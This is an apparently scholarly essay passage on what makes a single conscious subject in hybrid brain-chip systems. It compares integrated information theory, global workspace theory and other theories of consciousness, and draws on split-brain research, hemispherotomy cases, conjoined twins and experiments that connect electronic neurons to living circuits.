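Tononi and Koch justify exclusion by arguing that if a neuron's effects already count towards one complex, counting them again towards a larger one would credit the neuron with more effects than it has. Albantakis and colleagues add a principle of maximal existence, according to which "what exists is what exists the most". They offer it as a good explanation rather than a proof.

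It isn't clear that the double counting would do any harm. A footballer's goal counts for both the player and the team, but it is still one goal. The postulate also has an odd consequence in the invented example. Suppose one extra wire raises the whole's φs from 9.9 to 10.1. The living brain's own φs stays at 10 and its neurons may behave almost as before, but it stops being a subject. This is awkward for a theory on which consciousness is intrinsic, meaning that it exists for the system itself and doesn't depend on anything outside. A defender can say that the woman's experience doesn't end, since a larger subject takes over. But the theory would still have replaced one subject with another because of a connection that made almost no difference to either.

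The postulate explains why a group of conscious people isn't itself conscious, a problem James illustrated with his twelve men. Tononi and Koch consider two people in conversation. Their brains influence each other, so the pair has some integration, but much less than either brain has alone. Under the postulate, there are therefore two subjects and no third one made up of both.

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, extends this reasoning to companies, courts and states. He thinks such groups really do have beliefs and goals, but that they have little or no experience. He relies on an older and simpler measure of integration, which he takes from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who doesn't accept the theory. Divide a system's elements into two groups, A and B. Leave A as it is, set every element of B at random, and see how uncertain A's next state becomes:

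EI(B→A) = H(Y_A | X_A)

Here X_A is A's present state, Y_A is its next state, and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Adding the same quantity for the other direction gives a total for that division of the system. The system's integration is the total for the division at which A and B depend on each other least, after adjusting for their sizes. If two switches each copy the other's last position, randomising one makes the other completely unpredictable, so each direction contributes one bit and the total is two. If each switch instead reverses its own position, the total is zero.

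List expects most groups to score low on integration. A large organisation usually consists of fairly self-contained units, and even its board would keep working in a more or less orderly way if some members started contributing at random. Most of the information processing also happens inside the members' heads, not between them. He concludes that a group is far less integrated than a mouse's brain. Eric Schwitzgebel had argued in the same year that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true, partly because it is so highly integrated. List replies that Schwitzgebel is using a looser notion of integration than the mathematical one. He adds that the exclusion postulate would by itself rule out group consciousness, since each member's brain is more integrated than the group. Schwitzgebel rejects that postulate, so only the argument from low integration counts against his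 view.

If an artificial hemisphere had only a narrow link to a living one, most of the processing would happen within each hemisphere, as it does within each member of a committee. List's reasons would then count against a single subject. They apply less easily to the colour chip, which has as many connections to the surrounding tissue as the old region had, so random output from it would disrupt the rest of the visual cortex. If the chip is not part of the woman's subject, the reason must be how the chip works internally.

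### Digital and neuromorphic chips

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, analysed pairs of small logic-gate systems in which one system, a basic computer, was programmed to simulate the other exactly. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) gives the numbers for one pair. Four gates form a single complex, but the 117-gate computer that simulates them has zero integrated information as a whole. Some of the computer's parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, score above zero, but their causal structure is unrelated to the simulated system. Findlay and colleagues conclude that the result holds whatever the simulated system does, and that a computer might simulate every neuron in a person's brain without having that person's experience.

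Tononi and Koch suspect that a computer breaks down into many tiny complexes, each running at the computer's clock speed, because each gate in a digital circuit takes input from only a few others and sends output to only a few. The program makes no difference, because integrated information theory applies to the transistors and not to the neurons they simulate. They compare this to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer.

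So the woman's chip is probably outside her subject. A set that included both her cortex and the chip's gates would contain many places where a cut made little difference, which would lower its φs. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the chip is made of. Tononi and Koch think some living circuits are outside the subject too, including loops that leave the cortex, pass through deeper structures and return to it. These loops can influence what a person experiences without contributing to it directly.

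This verdict is an extrapolation, because Findlay and colleagues analysed complete computers, not components surrounded by cortex. The theory also allows a group of small parts to count as one element if the system is more integrated when described at that coarser scale. Tononi and Koch apply this idea to the internet, where each computer might count as one element that is either on or off. The colour chip, or each of its output channels, could perhaps count as an element of the woman's complex in the same way. It would then be part of the conscious subject, but it would add far less to her experience than the thousands of neurons it replaced.

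If the chip is outside the boundary, the woman's experience lacks whatever the colour region used to contribute, but she still calls tomatoes red. She is in the same position as Chalmers's Joe. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses the gradual replacement of neurons to object to what the theory implies about digital hardware. The theory's defenders accept the consequence. Tononi and Koch say that behaviour is a good first guide to consciousness in evolved creatures, but that with machines one has to look at the circuitry.

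The chip might also change the number of subjects. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes three small networks that implement the same function. The first two are complexes with the same φs, but the second has a poorer causal structure and so a lower Φ. The third has a φs of zero and splits into two smaller complexes. Suppose the colour region had been the main link between two other parts of the woman's cortex. The chip that replaced it would still carry every signal between them. But the chip counts as fixed background for any candidate set that excludes it, so the signals passing through it don't add to that set's integration. The two parts of the cortex could then be separate complexes, which would make the woman two subjects without changing her behaviour or her reports.

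Neuromorphic hardware might avoid these problems. Its electronic neurons are separate physical parts that act directly on one another, and each can have many inputs and outputs. Tononi and Koch see no reason why such hardware couldn't one day approach human-level consciousness, provided it didn't rely on software running on a digital computer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) makes the same point about a silicon brain whose causal structure is very similar to that of a natural brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* accordingly classes the theory as neither functionalism nor biological naturalism. Under the theory, a densely wired neuromorphic colour region could belong to the woman's subject, as in the right-hand column of the invented table.

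Tononi and Koch hold that even an inactive neuron contributes to experience as long as it could have fired, because its silence also constrains what the system did before and will do next. If a drug prevented that neuron from firing, the neuron would stop contributing, even though its activity would be the same. Gidon, Aru and Larkum's idle devices took away a network's ability to respond differently without changing what it did. They are therefore a puzzle for functionalists but not for Tononi and Koch's theory.

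Many critics think high integration is too easy to achieve. List reports Aaronson's example of a system that does difficult but mechanical arithmetic and scores very high on integration, though nothing about it suggests a mind. Tononi and Koch accept that a light sensor connected to one bit of memory has a minimal experience. They compare it to matter one degree above absolute zero, which still contains some heat but is, for practical purposes, as cold as anything gets. List needs only the weaker claim that consciousness requires high integration. On that claim, a low score would show that the chip was not part of the woman's subject, but a score of 12 for the whole wouldn't show that it was.

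### One workspace or two?

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, starts from what consciousness does for the brain. Many specialised processes, such as those that analyse colour, recognise faces or prepare speech, work in parallel and without consciousness. Their results compete for a place in a workspace that holds very little at a time. A strong stimulus or the person's attention can help a result win. The workspace then broadcasts the winning content widely to the specialised processes, so that the person can remember it, talk about it and act on it. On this theory, a content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it in this way.

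The woman's chip is one of the specialised processes. When its result wins the competition and "red" reaches the rest of her brain, she consciously sees red. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that conventional computers apparently can select and distribute information, so the theory gives no reason to treat a digital chip differently from living tissue. Whether the chip is inside the subject depends on whether the subject is defined as the workspace alone or also includes the processes that supply it. If the subject is only the workspace, the chip is outside, but so was the living colour region, so the operation does not move the boundary.

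An artificial hemisphere is a harder case. Suppose that the living and electronic hemispheres enter their results in one competition and both receive whatever wins. Then there is one workspace and presumably one subject, who is conscious of things that either hemisphere detected. But each hemisphere might instead hold its own competition and broadcast the winner only to its own processes. A cable could carry each winner to the other hemisphere, where it would have to compete again. The living hemisphere might then broadcast the sight of a door while the electronic one broadcast the sight of a chair, because each sight had lost the competition on the other side. In that case, there seem to be two subjects who exchange information.

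Some contents might always reach both hemispheres. Suppose a friend's voice reaches every process in both, while the door reaches only processes in the living hemisphere and the chair only those in the electronic one. If a single broadcast carries the voice everywhere, the result looks like partial unity. If the living hemisphere broadcasts the voice and the electronic hemisphere then broadcasts it again, there seem to be two token experiences of the voice and two complete streams. Engineers could probably find out which had happened, although Hurley thought no one could do so by introspection. They would still need to know how many processes a broadcast must reach to count as global, which the core of the theory does not specify.

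Albantakis argues that most theories of consciousness are too vague about mechanisms to apply to an arbitrary physical system, and she asks what a workspace would look like if someone built one. She adds that a few interacting neurons can often implement the mechanisms a theory requires. If a workspace can be that small, an ordinary brain might contain several, and so might a chip. A workspace theorist could answer that "global" is relative to the whole system, so a tiny circuit within a brain doesn't qualify, but for a hybrid this assumes we already know what the whole system is.

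The theory also applies to groups. List observes that, to satisfy it, an organisation would need only a suitable way of collecting and redistributing information. He doubts that this would give the organisation experience, and he quotes Chalmers's objection that nothing in the theory explains why the contents of the workspace feel like anything. Some philosophers reply that once we have explained what the system does, no further explanation is needed. Others accept the puzzle but say that experience could depend on broadcast even if no one can see why. That would be enough for drawing boundaries, since a criterion can pick out the right subjects without explaining why they have experiences.

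### Monitoring, feedback and fields

According to higher-order theories, the woman's state of seeing red is conscious if she also represents herself as being in that state, through something like an inner perception or a thought. List explains that some versions require her to form this representation, while others require only that she be disposed to. On these theories, experiences naturally count as unified when one such representation covers them all, or when several attribute them to the same self. The processes that monitor the woman's vision receive the same signals from the chip as they did from the tissue, so they represent her as seeing red. The chip supplies a state for her brain to monitor but wouldn't be a subject by itself. An artificial hemisphere that monitored its own states might be one.

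Recurrent-processing theories, championed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, place consciousness earlier. In this view, when light reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas without producing any experience. Experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and the exchange continues. On the simplest reading, contents are unified when they take part in the same loop. The woman's chip responds to signals from its neighbours as the tissue did, so those loops run through it. But the old region also had loops inside it, and the chip may not. Tononi and Koch point out that a network without feedback can match the outputs of one with feedback, at least over a limited number of steps. If the chip lacks such loops, a theorist who thought they produced the experience of colour would expect that experience to vanish, while one who thought only loops between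 regions mattered would have no reason to expect this.

Electromagnetic-field theories identify consciousness with all or part of the field that the brain's electrical activity produces. Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist who defends one such theory, thinks this accounts for unity because the activity of millions of separate neurons combines in one continuous field. A digital chip that replaced the brain's colour region and sent the right signals to its neighbours would still produce a field with a very different pattern from that of living cortex. On these theories, the chip would probably not contribute an experience of red, and it might leave a gap in the field. This is a stronger claim than Milinkovic and Aru's point that fields affect nearby cells, because engineers could correct for those effects and the field would still have the wrong pattern. Resonance theories depend on timing instead,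 because they tie unity to shared rhythms.

Apart from the exclusion postulate, most of these criteria were by-products of attempts to explain something other than the boundary of a subject. Several verdicts in the table are inferences from a theory's main claim.

| Theory | What makes one subject | The woman's digital chip | Main objection to the criterion | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | The set of elements with the highest φs among those that overlap | Probably outside; parts of it may be tiny separate subjects | One extra wire can end a subject whose own workings have hardly changed | Tononi and Koch: counting overlapping sets would count the same causes twice |
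| Global workspace | One competition and one broadcast | Inside, if the living region was | Wide availability doesn't explain why anything feels like something | Experience may depend on broadcast even if nobody can explain why |
| Higher-order | One representation of several mental states, or one self to which they are attributed | Supplies states for the living brain to monitor; not a second subject | Many animals seem conscious but may be unable to think about their own experiences | A simple form of inner monitoring, or a disposition to monitor, may be enough |
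| Recurrent processing | Feedback loops that connect the contents | Inside if loops between regions are enough; doubtful if the region's internal loops matter | A brain has many separate loops, which might make many small subjects | Only loops that link widespread areas may form a subject |
| Electromagnetic field | One continuous field | Probably outside | Fields have no obvious edge and extend beyond the skull | They weaken rapidly with distance, and their structure may mark off enclosed regions |

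## How much connection does a single perspective need?

Nobody has joined an artificial hemisphere to a living one, so only theory can suggest whether a narrow link would make them one subject. The best evidence of how a person's perspective depends on connections inside the brain comes from patients whose corpus callosum has been cut. This bundle of about 200 million fibres links the two hemispheres, and Koch, in *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, compares it to a ribbon cable. Surgeons have been cutting it since the 1940s because doing so can stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. The operation leaves deeper parts of the brain joined.

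### The classic tests

Researchers who examined these patients in the 1940s found surprisingly little wrong with them. Thomasy's *Split Brain Syndrome* reports that they did about as well on vision and language tests as before the operation and managed daily life without difficulty. Roger Sperry, a neurobiologist at Caltech, had seen odd behaviour in cats and monkeys after similar surgery, but only under carefully controlled conditions. In the 1960s he and his student Michael Gazzaniga tested people under such conditions.

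Their method relies on how the brain is wired. The left hemisphere receives what lies to the right of the point a person is looking at, receives touch from and controls the right hand, and in most people produces speech. The right hemisphere handles the left side of the view and the left hand. A picture shown on one side too briefly for the eyes to move therefore reaches only one hemisphere directly.

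The three patients in a 1967 study easily named objects they saw on the right or held in the right hand, but they couldn't name anything on the left. Yet when a picture appeared on the left, they could pick out the matching object with the left hand. Gazzaniga and Sperry concluded that "two separate spheres of conscious experience may proceed concurrently" in one patient.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe a test in which the word "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says he saw "dog" and his left hand draws a fire, but he never reports a hot dog. Each hemisphere has processed its own word, but nothing in the patient's behaviour combines them. This is William James's puzzle about twelve men who each have one word, with two hemispheres in place of the men.

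In one guessing game, a digit appeared on a patient's left. He guessed numbers aloud while his left hand pointed up or down for "higher" or "lower", until he said the right one. This seems to show two minds even more clearly, but *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) suggests that one person may have known the answer all along and had trouble putting it into words, and that the game helped him do so.

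### Pinto's challenge

If a split-brain patient contains two separate perceivers, the patient should do well with things on the right when answering by speech or with the right hand, and with things on the left when answering with the left hand. Yair Pinto, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and his colleagues tested this systematically with two patients in *Split brain* (2017). The patients detected and located dots, matched the orientation of rectangles, and named or matched shapes and pictures. They answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right hand, while an eye-tracker confirmed that they were looking at the centre of the screen.

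The accuracy of the split-brain patients tested by Pinto's group often depended heavily on which side something appeared, but not on how they responded. They could report aloud or with either hand that something had appeared on the left, and where it was. They also identified it well above chance. These results held when the patients felt highly confident, and Pinto's group took that confidence as a sign of conscious perception. But like earlier patients, they couldn't tell whether a shape on the left matched a shape on the right.

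Pinto's group concluded that split-brain surgery divides perception without producing two perceivers. In *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (University of Amsterdam, 2017), Pinto says the hemispheres can then exchange perhaps one bit per second, less than a conversation carries. If he is right on both points, a single perspective needs very little connection.

The failure to compare shapes is odd if one person sees both of them. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) examined this failure more closely in a patient they call DDC. They showed him two shapes for 0.12 seconds and asked whether they were the same and how sure he was. He did better than chance when both shapes were on one side, but no better than chance when there was one on each side. Yet he said the trials with a shape on each side were easier, and he was highly confident on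 52 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent of the others.

DDC's case is a reason to doubt that introspection can reliably detect unity, and Bayne relies on it to some extent. DDC apparently took his view of the screen to be whole, although his brain no longer integrated the two sides in the usual way. Like DDC, someone with an artificial hemisphere might be sure that nothing was missing and be wrong about what they could do.

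Pinto and colleagues accept that the surgery may have damaged DDC's insight into his own abilities, but they prefer to think he had lost a fast, automatic route through the callosum and kept a slow, deliberate one. To test this, they showed him a square or a circle on one side and then, after a pause, a symbol on the same side or the other. A question mark meant he should report the shape, and a cross meant he should choose the cross instead. He could combine the shape and the symbol even when they had gone to different hemispheres.

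### How does the information get across?

Some information probably travels between the hemispheres through the connections that surgeons leave intact. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. When people press a button in response to a flash of light, they take slightly longer if the flash and the hand are on opposite sides, because the signal has to cross between hemispheres. Patients still respond after a complete cut, so some signal still crosses, but their reaction times suggest that it takes a slower route. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, a meta-analysis of individual patients' data, puts their delay at about 36 to 61 milliseconds, longer than in healthy people.

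Each hemisphere also has some control over the upper arm on its own side. This might help explain why either hand can point to a stimulus, but not why the patient can talk about a shape on the left.

Gazzaniga and the neurologist Lukas Volz favour cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere triggers a small movement that the other can detect. A slight eye movement or facial twitch might indicate where something appeared, or which of a few familiar items it was. Pinto and colleagues reply that patients don't need to develop such tricks, because in ordinary life they move their eyes and both hemispheres see everything. They add that a cue could probably carry no more than one bit, too little for most of the 2017 tasks.

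That answer is fair for the tasks with many possible responses, but it works less well for their later experiment with DDC, where choosing between a square and a circle takes only one bit and the pause left time to pass it on. A patient might also have learned to cue over years of living with a divided brain, even without needing to.

Bekir and colleagues tested three more patients with complete cuts and found the classic pattern. One of them, TJ, insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenters placed an object in her left hand. Yet when they touched a finger of that hand, she could use her left thumb to show where. Bekir's group found no evidence of the unified responding that Pinto's group reported, and suggests that cross-cueing explains Pinto's results. However, Bekir's patients had undergone surgery between six months and about three years earlier, while many split-brain patients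 in the literature have had much longer to adapt. The study also used simple bedside tasks with few trials. Both groups may have described their own patients correctly.

### One subject, two, or something in between

Koch thinks that such patients have "two conscious minds in one skull", but this is hard to reconcile with their everyday lives. They say they feel unchanged, and they behave like anyone else, apart from incidents soon after surgery, such as a hand that seems to act by itself. De Haan and colleagues find it unlikely that a conscious but mute right hemisphere would never have made itself known. But two subjects who share a body, a past and nearly all their surroundings might seldom have reason to disagree, so the argument isn't decisive.

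Pinto's reading, one subject with divided perception, fits everyday behaviour better. De Haan and colleagues compare it to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync, so the viewer has both but can't fit them together. As with Sperling's letters, a failed comparison doesn't prove that there are two subjects, nor do successful reports prove that there is one. The left hemisphere can name a shape on the left side of the screen if it receives enough information about it, whether or not the right hemisphere has a perspective of its own.

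Partial unity is another possibility. Emotional arousal seems to reach both hemispheres, probably through the deeper structures they share. A patient might therefore experience a single feeling of unease together with the word "hot", and also together with the word "dog", without experiencing the two words together. But no test so far distinguishes this from duplication, in which each of two streams of experience has its own feeling of unease.

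The dispute also matters for theories of consciousness. De Haan and colleagues say that integrated information theory implies two subjects in a split-brain patient, because information is far more integrated within each hemisphere than between them. Global workspace theory seems to imply the same, since each hemisphere has its own frontal areas from which to broadcast. Victor Lamme's recurrent-processing theory allows for one subject, because Lamme thinks even an ordinary mind contains conscious contents that are not integrated with one another. Good evidence that split-brain patients have a single perspective would be a serious problem for the first two theories.

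In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, which presents an early version of integrated information theory, Tononi modelled two hemispheres joined by callosal connections. Cutting the connections replaced one large complex with two smaller ones, but left a third, much less integrated complex that included both hemispheres and a source of shared input beneath them. The theory's exclusion postulate now rules out that third complex because it overlaps the other two.

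De Haan's review has authors from both sides of the dispute, and they agree that the evidence can't yet settle it. One experiment they propose would ask a patient to choose silently among four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity. A scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers picking at random should agree only about a quarter of the time. Unrelated choices would count heavily against a single mind. Constant agreement would be weaker evidence for one, because one hemisphere might influence the other through the connections that remain. Something similar might be tried with an artificial hemisphere.

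### A centimetre of fibre

A patient known as BT was supposed to have his whole callosum cut, but an artery became congested during the operation. The surgeon stopped with about a centimetre left at the back, in the splenium, which anatomists usually associate with vision. The researchers therefore expected BT to combine what he saw on the left and right but to fail when touch or language had to cross between the hemispheres.

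He didn't fail at anything they tried. The table gives some of Bekir and colleagues' results as the number of correct trials.

| Task | Must information cross? | BT | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | Yes | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | Not tested |
| Feel a touch on one hand and show the place on the same hand | No | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
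| Feel a touch on one hand and show the place on the other | Yes | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object in the left hand | Yes | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

BT could also judge whether the numbers of fingers on his two sides matched, and got nine out of ten right. He copied patterns with coloured blocks and followed spoken instructions equally well with either hand. Some of the complete patients' failures rest on very few trials, and NR's score of three objects out of five is weak evidence that he couldn't do the task. But BT's results are nearly perfect throughout, and the difference between TJ's two touch results is too large to be chance.

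Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, examined brain activity in the same group of patients. According to Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, the study compared four patients with complete cuts and two with partial ones, all scanned at rest, with 100 healthy adults. In the patients with complete cuts, activity in the two hemispheres was largely no longer synchronised. In BT, who had lost about 90 per cent of the callosum, it was almost as synchronised as in healthy people, even in regions that the surviving fibres don't directly connect.

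BT's brain had probably reorganised itself by the time researchers first tested him, almost six years after his operation. Earlier patients with only the splenium left had trouble with some tasks when tested within six months of surgery. Another patient who still had difficulties may have kept less of the splenium than BT did, so there may also be a threshold below which the brain can't compensate. BT's case alone can't show whether time or the amount of remaining fibre mattered more. The tests may also have missed functions of the front of the callosum.

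Michael Miller, who worked on both studies, goes further in *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), suggesting that a unified conscious experience may need only the critical section at the back. He also asks whether unity is all or nothing. We can't tell from the measurements, because they show only that information was available across BT's brain and that the brain's activity was coordinated. That is good evidence of access unity, but it supports phenomenal unity only as strongly as access unity does in anyone else.

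People born without a corpus callosum often show none of the usual signs of disconnection, so how many callosal fibres a brain can do without apparently depends on when it loses them. This is encouraging for the case Benitez and colleagues imagine, in which a child grows up with a chip, because a brain that develops around a narrow link may use it much better than an adult brain would.

### What can one hemisphere do alone?

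A single hemisphere can support a conscious person. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire diseased hemisphere, and Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, notes that some of these patients go on to finish college and hold regular jobs. The Wada test has a similar effect for a few minutes. Doctors inject a barbiturate into the artery that supplies one hemisphere, then check whether the patient can still speak and remember. (The drug usually misses part of the hemisphere.)

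Blackmon uses these cases to argue that an ordinary brain has several minds at once. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Whether a physical thing is conscious, and what its experience is like, depends only on its intrinsic physical properties.
2. While the right hemisphere is anaesthetised, the left is conscious.
3. The left hemisphere was already there before the injection, working in much the same way.
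4. So it was already conscious, and the same goes for the right.

Together with the mind of the whole brain, that makes at least three minds. The argument also applies to smaller regions, so there could be many more.

Step 3 is open to doubt because a hemisphere that suddenly stops receiving signals from its partner will change its own activity, and that change might make it a separate subject. A defender of the exclusion postulate would reject step 1, since the postulate implies that adding a single wire can end a subject's existence. Blackmon's principle avoids that awkward result, but it would mean that the living part of a hybrid might remain a subject no matter how tightly engineers coupled it to the hardware.

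In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut a hemisphere's connections to the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. Blackmon worries that the isolated hemisphere might still be conscious, with no senses and no way to act. In 2025, Michele Colombo and colleagues reported evidence on this from recordings of children's electrical brain activity before the operation and months or years afterwards. After the operation, the isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep or anaesthesia while the children were awake.

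This suggests that the isolated tissue was contributing little or nothing to anyone's experience, though slow waves are only indirect evidence and the disconnected hemisphere had no way to report what it experienced. The tissue was probably inactive in this way because it had lost the input from the brainstem and thalamus that normally keeps the cortex awake, which each hemisphere of a split-brain patient still has. So a large piece of living human cortex may add no experience without the right support, and we can't assume that the living part of a hybrid is the conscious part.

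### Brains that grew joined

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins who were born joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which pass most sensory signals on to the cortex. According to reports summarised in *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024), each twin can describe what the other's eyes see, feel where someone touches the other's body, and move some of the other's limbs. When something hurts one, both react. The twins also say that they can talk to each other silently, a claim that Zohny and Savulescu believe nobody has tested.

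In the best-known story, which Susan Dominus reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011, Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana didn't. The family had found this out when Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue while only Krista was eating it. Zohny and Savulescu instead describe Krista reacting with aversion to what Tatiana eats. Both accounts could be true of different foods, but much of what people say about the twins comes from relatives, journalists and film-makers, and such anecdotes are no substitute for a blind taste test.

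If the ketchup story is accurate, both twins experienced the taste but had different opinions of it. That is easiest to understand if there are two subjects. The story doesn't show whether they shared one token experience of the taste or each had their own, as two people do when they eat from the same bowl.

Hirstein (2008), in *Mindmelding*, thinks that two people really could share an experience. He separates conscious representations, such as the sight of a blue sky, from the executive processes that plan, decide, check for mistakes and stop unwise actions. The representations are mainly towards the back of the cortex, and the executive processes are mainly in the prefrontal lobes. In his view, the executive processes also produce much of a person's momentary sense of being a self, and being aware of the sky consists of these processes interacting with a representation of it.

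He then imagines surgeons cutting the fibres between the back of one person's brain and that person's prefrontal lobes, and connecting them to someone else's prefrontal lobes instead. He predicts that the second person would directly experience what the first person's brain was representing. The experience would presumably feel like the second person's own, because their executive processes would supply the sense of self.

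Hirstein argues that the two components can be separated, citing people with damage to the anterior cingulate, a frontal region, who lie awake without responding to anything. Those who recover say that they perceived what was happening and understood what doctors asked, but had no impulse to act. Their accounts support a distinction between perceiving and willing, but are weaker evidence that perception could exist without any executive processes, since these patients could later remember and report what they had perceived.

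Searle would object that a conscious state can't exist apart from the subject who has it, so it can't be transferred to someone else. Bayne's way of counting experiences also implies that the second person can have an experience exactly like the first person's, but not the same one. If experiences are counted by their physical basis, the second person can have the same experience, located in the first person's cortex. The surgery might work as Hirstein describes without settling which view is right.

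His distinction is still useful for hybrids. If an artificial visual area supplied representations to a living person's prefrontal lobes, the person would treat the sights as their own and say so. If the area's activity was itself conscious, Hirstein's view implies that its experience would belong to that person and not to a second subject inside the chip. If it wasn't, the person could behave the same way, with the living brain producing all of the experience.

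### Fibres and channels

Current implants have far fewer connections than the callosum. The device that Neuralink first implanted in a patient in 2024 has 1,024 electrodes. A callosum of 200 million fibres has nearly 200,000 for each electrode, though estimates of the total vary and Miller gives 250 million. If BT kept about a tenth of his fibres, he still had about 20 million, or roughly 20,000 for each electrode.

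An electrode isn't equivalent to a fibre, however, because a fibre carries the signals of one neuron, while an electrode may pick up several nearby neurons or stimulate a whole group at once. Many implants only record or only stimulate, so their channels may all carry information in one direction. The location of the channels also matters. A thousand electrodes in the motor cortex may reveal what movement a person intends but nothing about what they see.

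Unity also doesn't seem to rise in proportion to the number of connections. A rhesus monkey has about 56 million callosal fibres, according to *Qualitative and quantitative analysis of the callosal projections*. That is about a quarter of the human number, but nobody concludes that the monkey's experience is a quarter as unified as a person's. At the other extreme, Zohny and Savulescu describe a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, in which two people watched a game similar to Tetris and used their brain signals to tell a third person whether to rotate a block. The third person received the answer through magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex. The brains communicated directly, but this gives no more reason to think that the players' experiences merged than if they had nodded or shaken their heads.

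How many channels are enough may also depend on what they connect. Under integrated information theory, a thousand channels might be plenty to join two small circuits but far too few to join two hemispheres, because each hemisphere is already so highly integrated. If so, making an artificial hemisphere more brain-like internally could make it harder to unite with the living one, unless engineers also added more channels between them.

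## Must living and electronic parts keep the same time?

A link between an artificial hemisphere and a living one could have enough channels and still be so slow that a signal arrives after the activity it belonged with has ended. This would matter a great deal if, as some theories claim, the parts of a brain support a single experience only while they show neural synchrony, a stable timing relation between the activity of separate groups of neurons. Synchronised groups need not be active at the same instant; one might always start a quarter of a cycle after the other.

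Experiments on small circuits show that living and electronic parts can synchronise. It is less clear whether they would have to synchronise to belong to one subject of experience, or whether synchrony would be enough.

### Electronic neurons in living circuits

Fourteen neurons in the California spiny lobster control the rhythm that moves food out of its stomach. They fire in bursts, in a fixed order, about once a second. Attila Szűcs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to this circuit in an experiment they published in 2000. According to a 1999 press release from their university, UCSD, removing crucial neurons left the others with an abnormal rhythm, and the normal rhythm returned when the researchers added the electronic neuron. Its parts cost $7.50, and it was based on a model with three variables, instead of the hundreds in a detailed description of a neuron.

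*Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons* (Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues, 1992) had already described connecting computer-model neurons to a living network in real time. The press release nevertheless calls the later work the first time artificial and biological neurons had worked together in a network.

A later paper from the San Diego laboratory, *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, by Pinto, Varona and colleagues, explains that Szűcs's device stood in for the AB neuron, which normally sets the pace, and worked with a pair of living cells known as PD neurons. (This Pinto is a physicist, not the psychologist who tested split-brain patients.) The group then connected a more elaborate electronic neuron to a living PD neuron. Their apparatus compared the voltages of the two cells and injected a current into the living one:

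current = G × (V_electronic − V_living)

The electronic neuron received the opposite current, and G set the strength of the connection. Without a connection, each cell kept its own rhythm. When G was positive, the current pulled the two voltages together and the cells burst at the same time. When G was negative and large enough, they burst alternately. Even with a positive connection, the individual spikes inside the bursts didn't coincide. Two electronic neurons behaved much the same at moderate strengths, and their spikes coincided only when the connection was stronger. Cells can therefore synchronize on a slow timescale without synchronizing on a faster one, and most theories that link synchrony to consciousness are about the faster one.

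Other laboratories have had similar results with other animals. In *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, Jung, Brauer and Abbas connected a chip to the isolated spinal cord of a lamprey and obtained stable oscillations when signals ran in both directions. In *Living-Neuron-Based Autogenerator*, Gerasimova, Beltyukova and colleagues (2023) paired an electronic circuit with slices of mouse hippocampus. Activity in the slice made the circuit oscillate, and the circuit's spikes then synchronized with those of the living neurons.

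The living part may also adjust. In *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, Prinz and Marder slowed the lobster's stomach rhythm by adding a model neuron, and over hours the living neurons sped up in response.

The living and electronic parts of a hybrid can share a strong rhythm and pass on less information because of it. In *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits*, Le Masson and colleagues (2002) built a hybrid version of the thalamus's relay between eye and cortex. Living relay neurons received simulated signals from a retina, and artificial neurons inhibited them in response to their activity. When the inhibition was weak, the relay neurons' output followed the retinal signals. Above a critical strength, the circuit began to oscillate and its output no longer matched its input. In a whole brain, this would cut the cortex off from the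 eyes, as happens in sleep.

Many of these experiments used the dynamic clamp, in which a computer or analogue circuit reads a living cell's voltage and injects current in response. Vassanelli and Mahmud (2016), in *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, point out that the technique needs an electrode inside the cell, which makes it unsuitable for large networks or long periods. Synchronising an artificial hemisphere with a living one would be a far larger task.

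### Neurons that play Pong

A chip with many electrodes can exchange signals with a large network of neurons without entering any of them. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a culture of mouse or human cortical cells grown on such a chip and connected to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Pulses at eight electrodes indicated where the ball was, and activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, the whole culture received a brief, predictable burst of pulses. When it missed, the culture received unpredictable pulses for four seconds.

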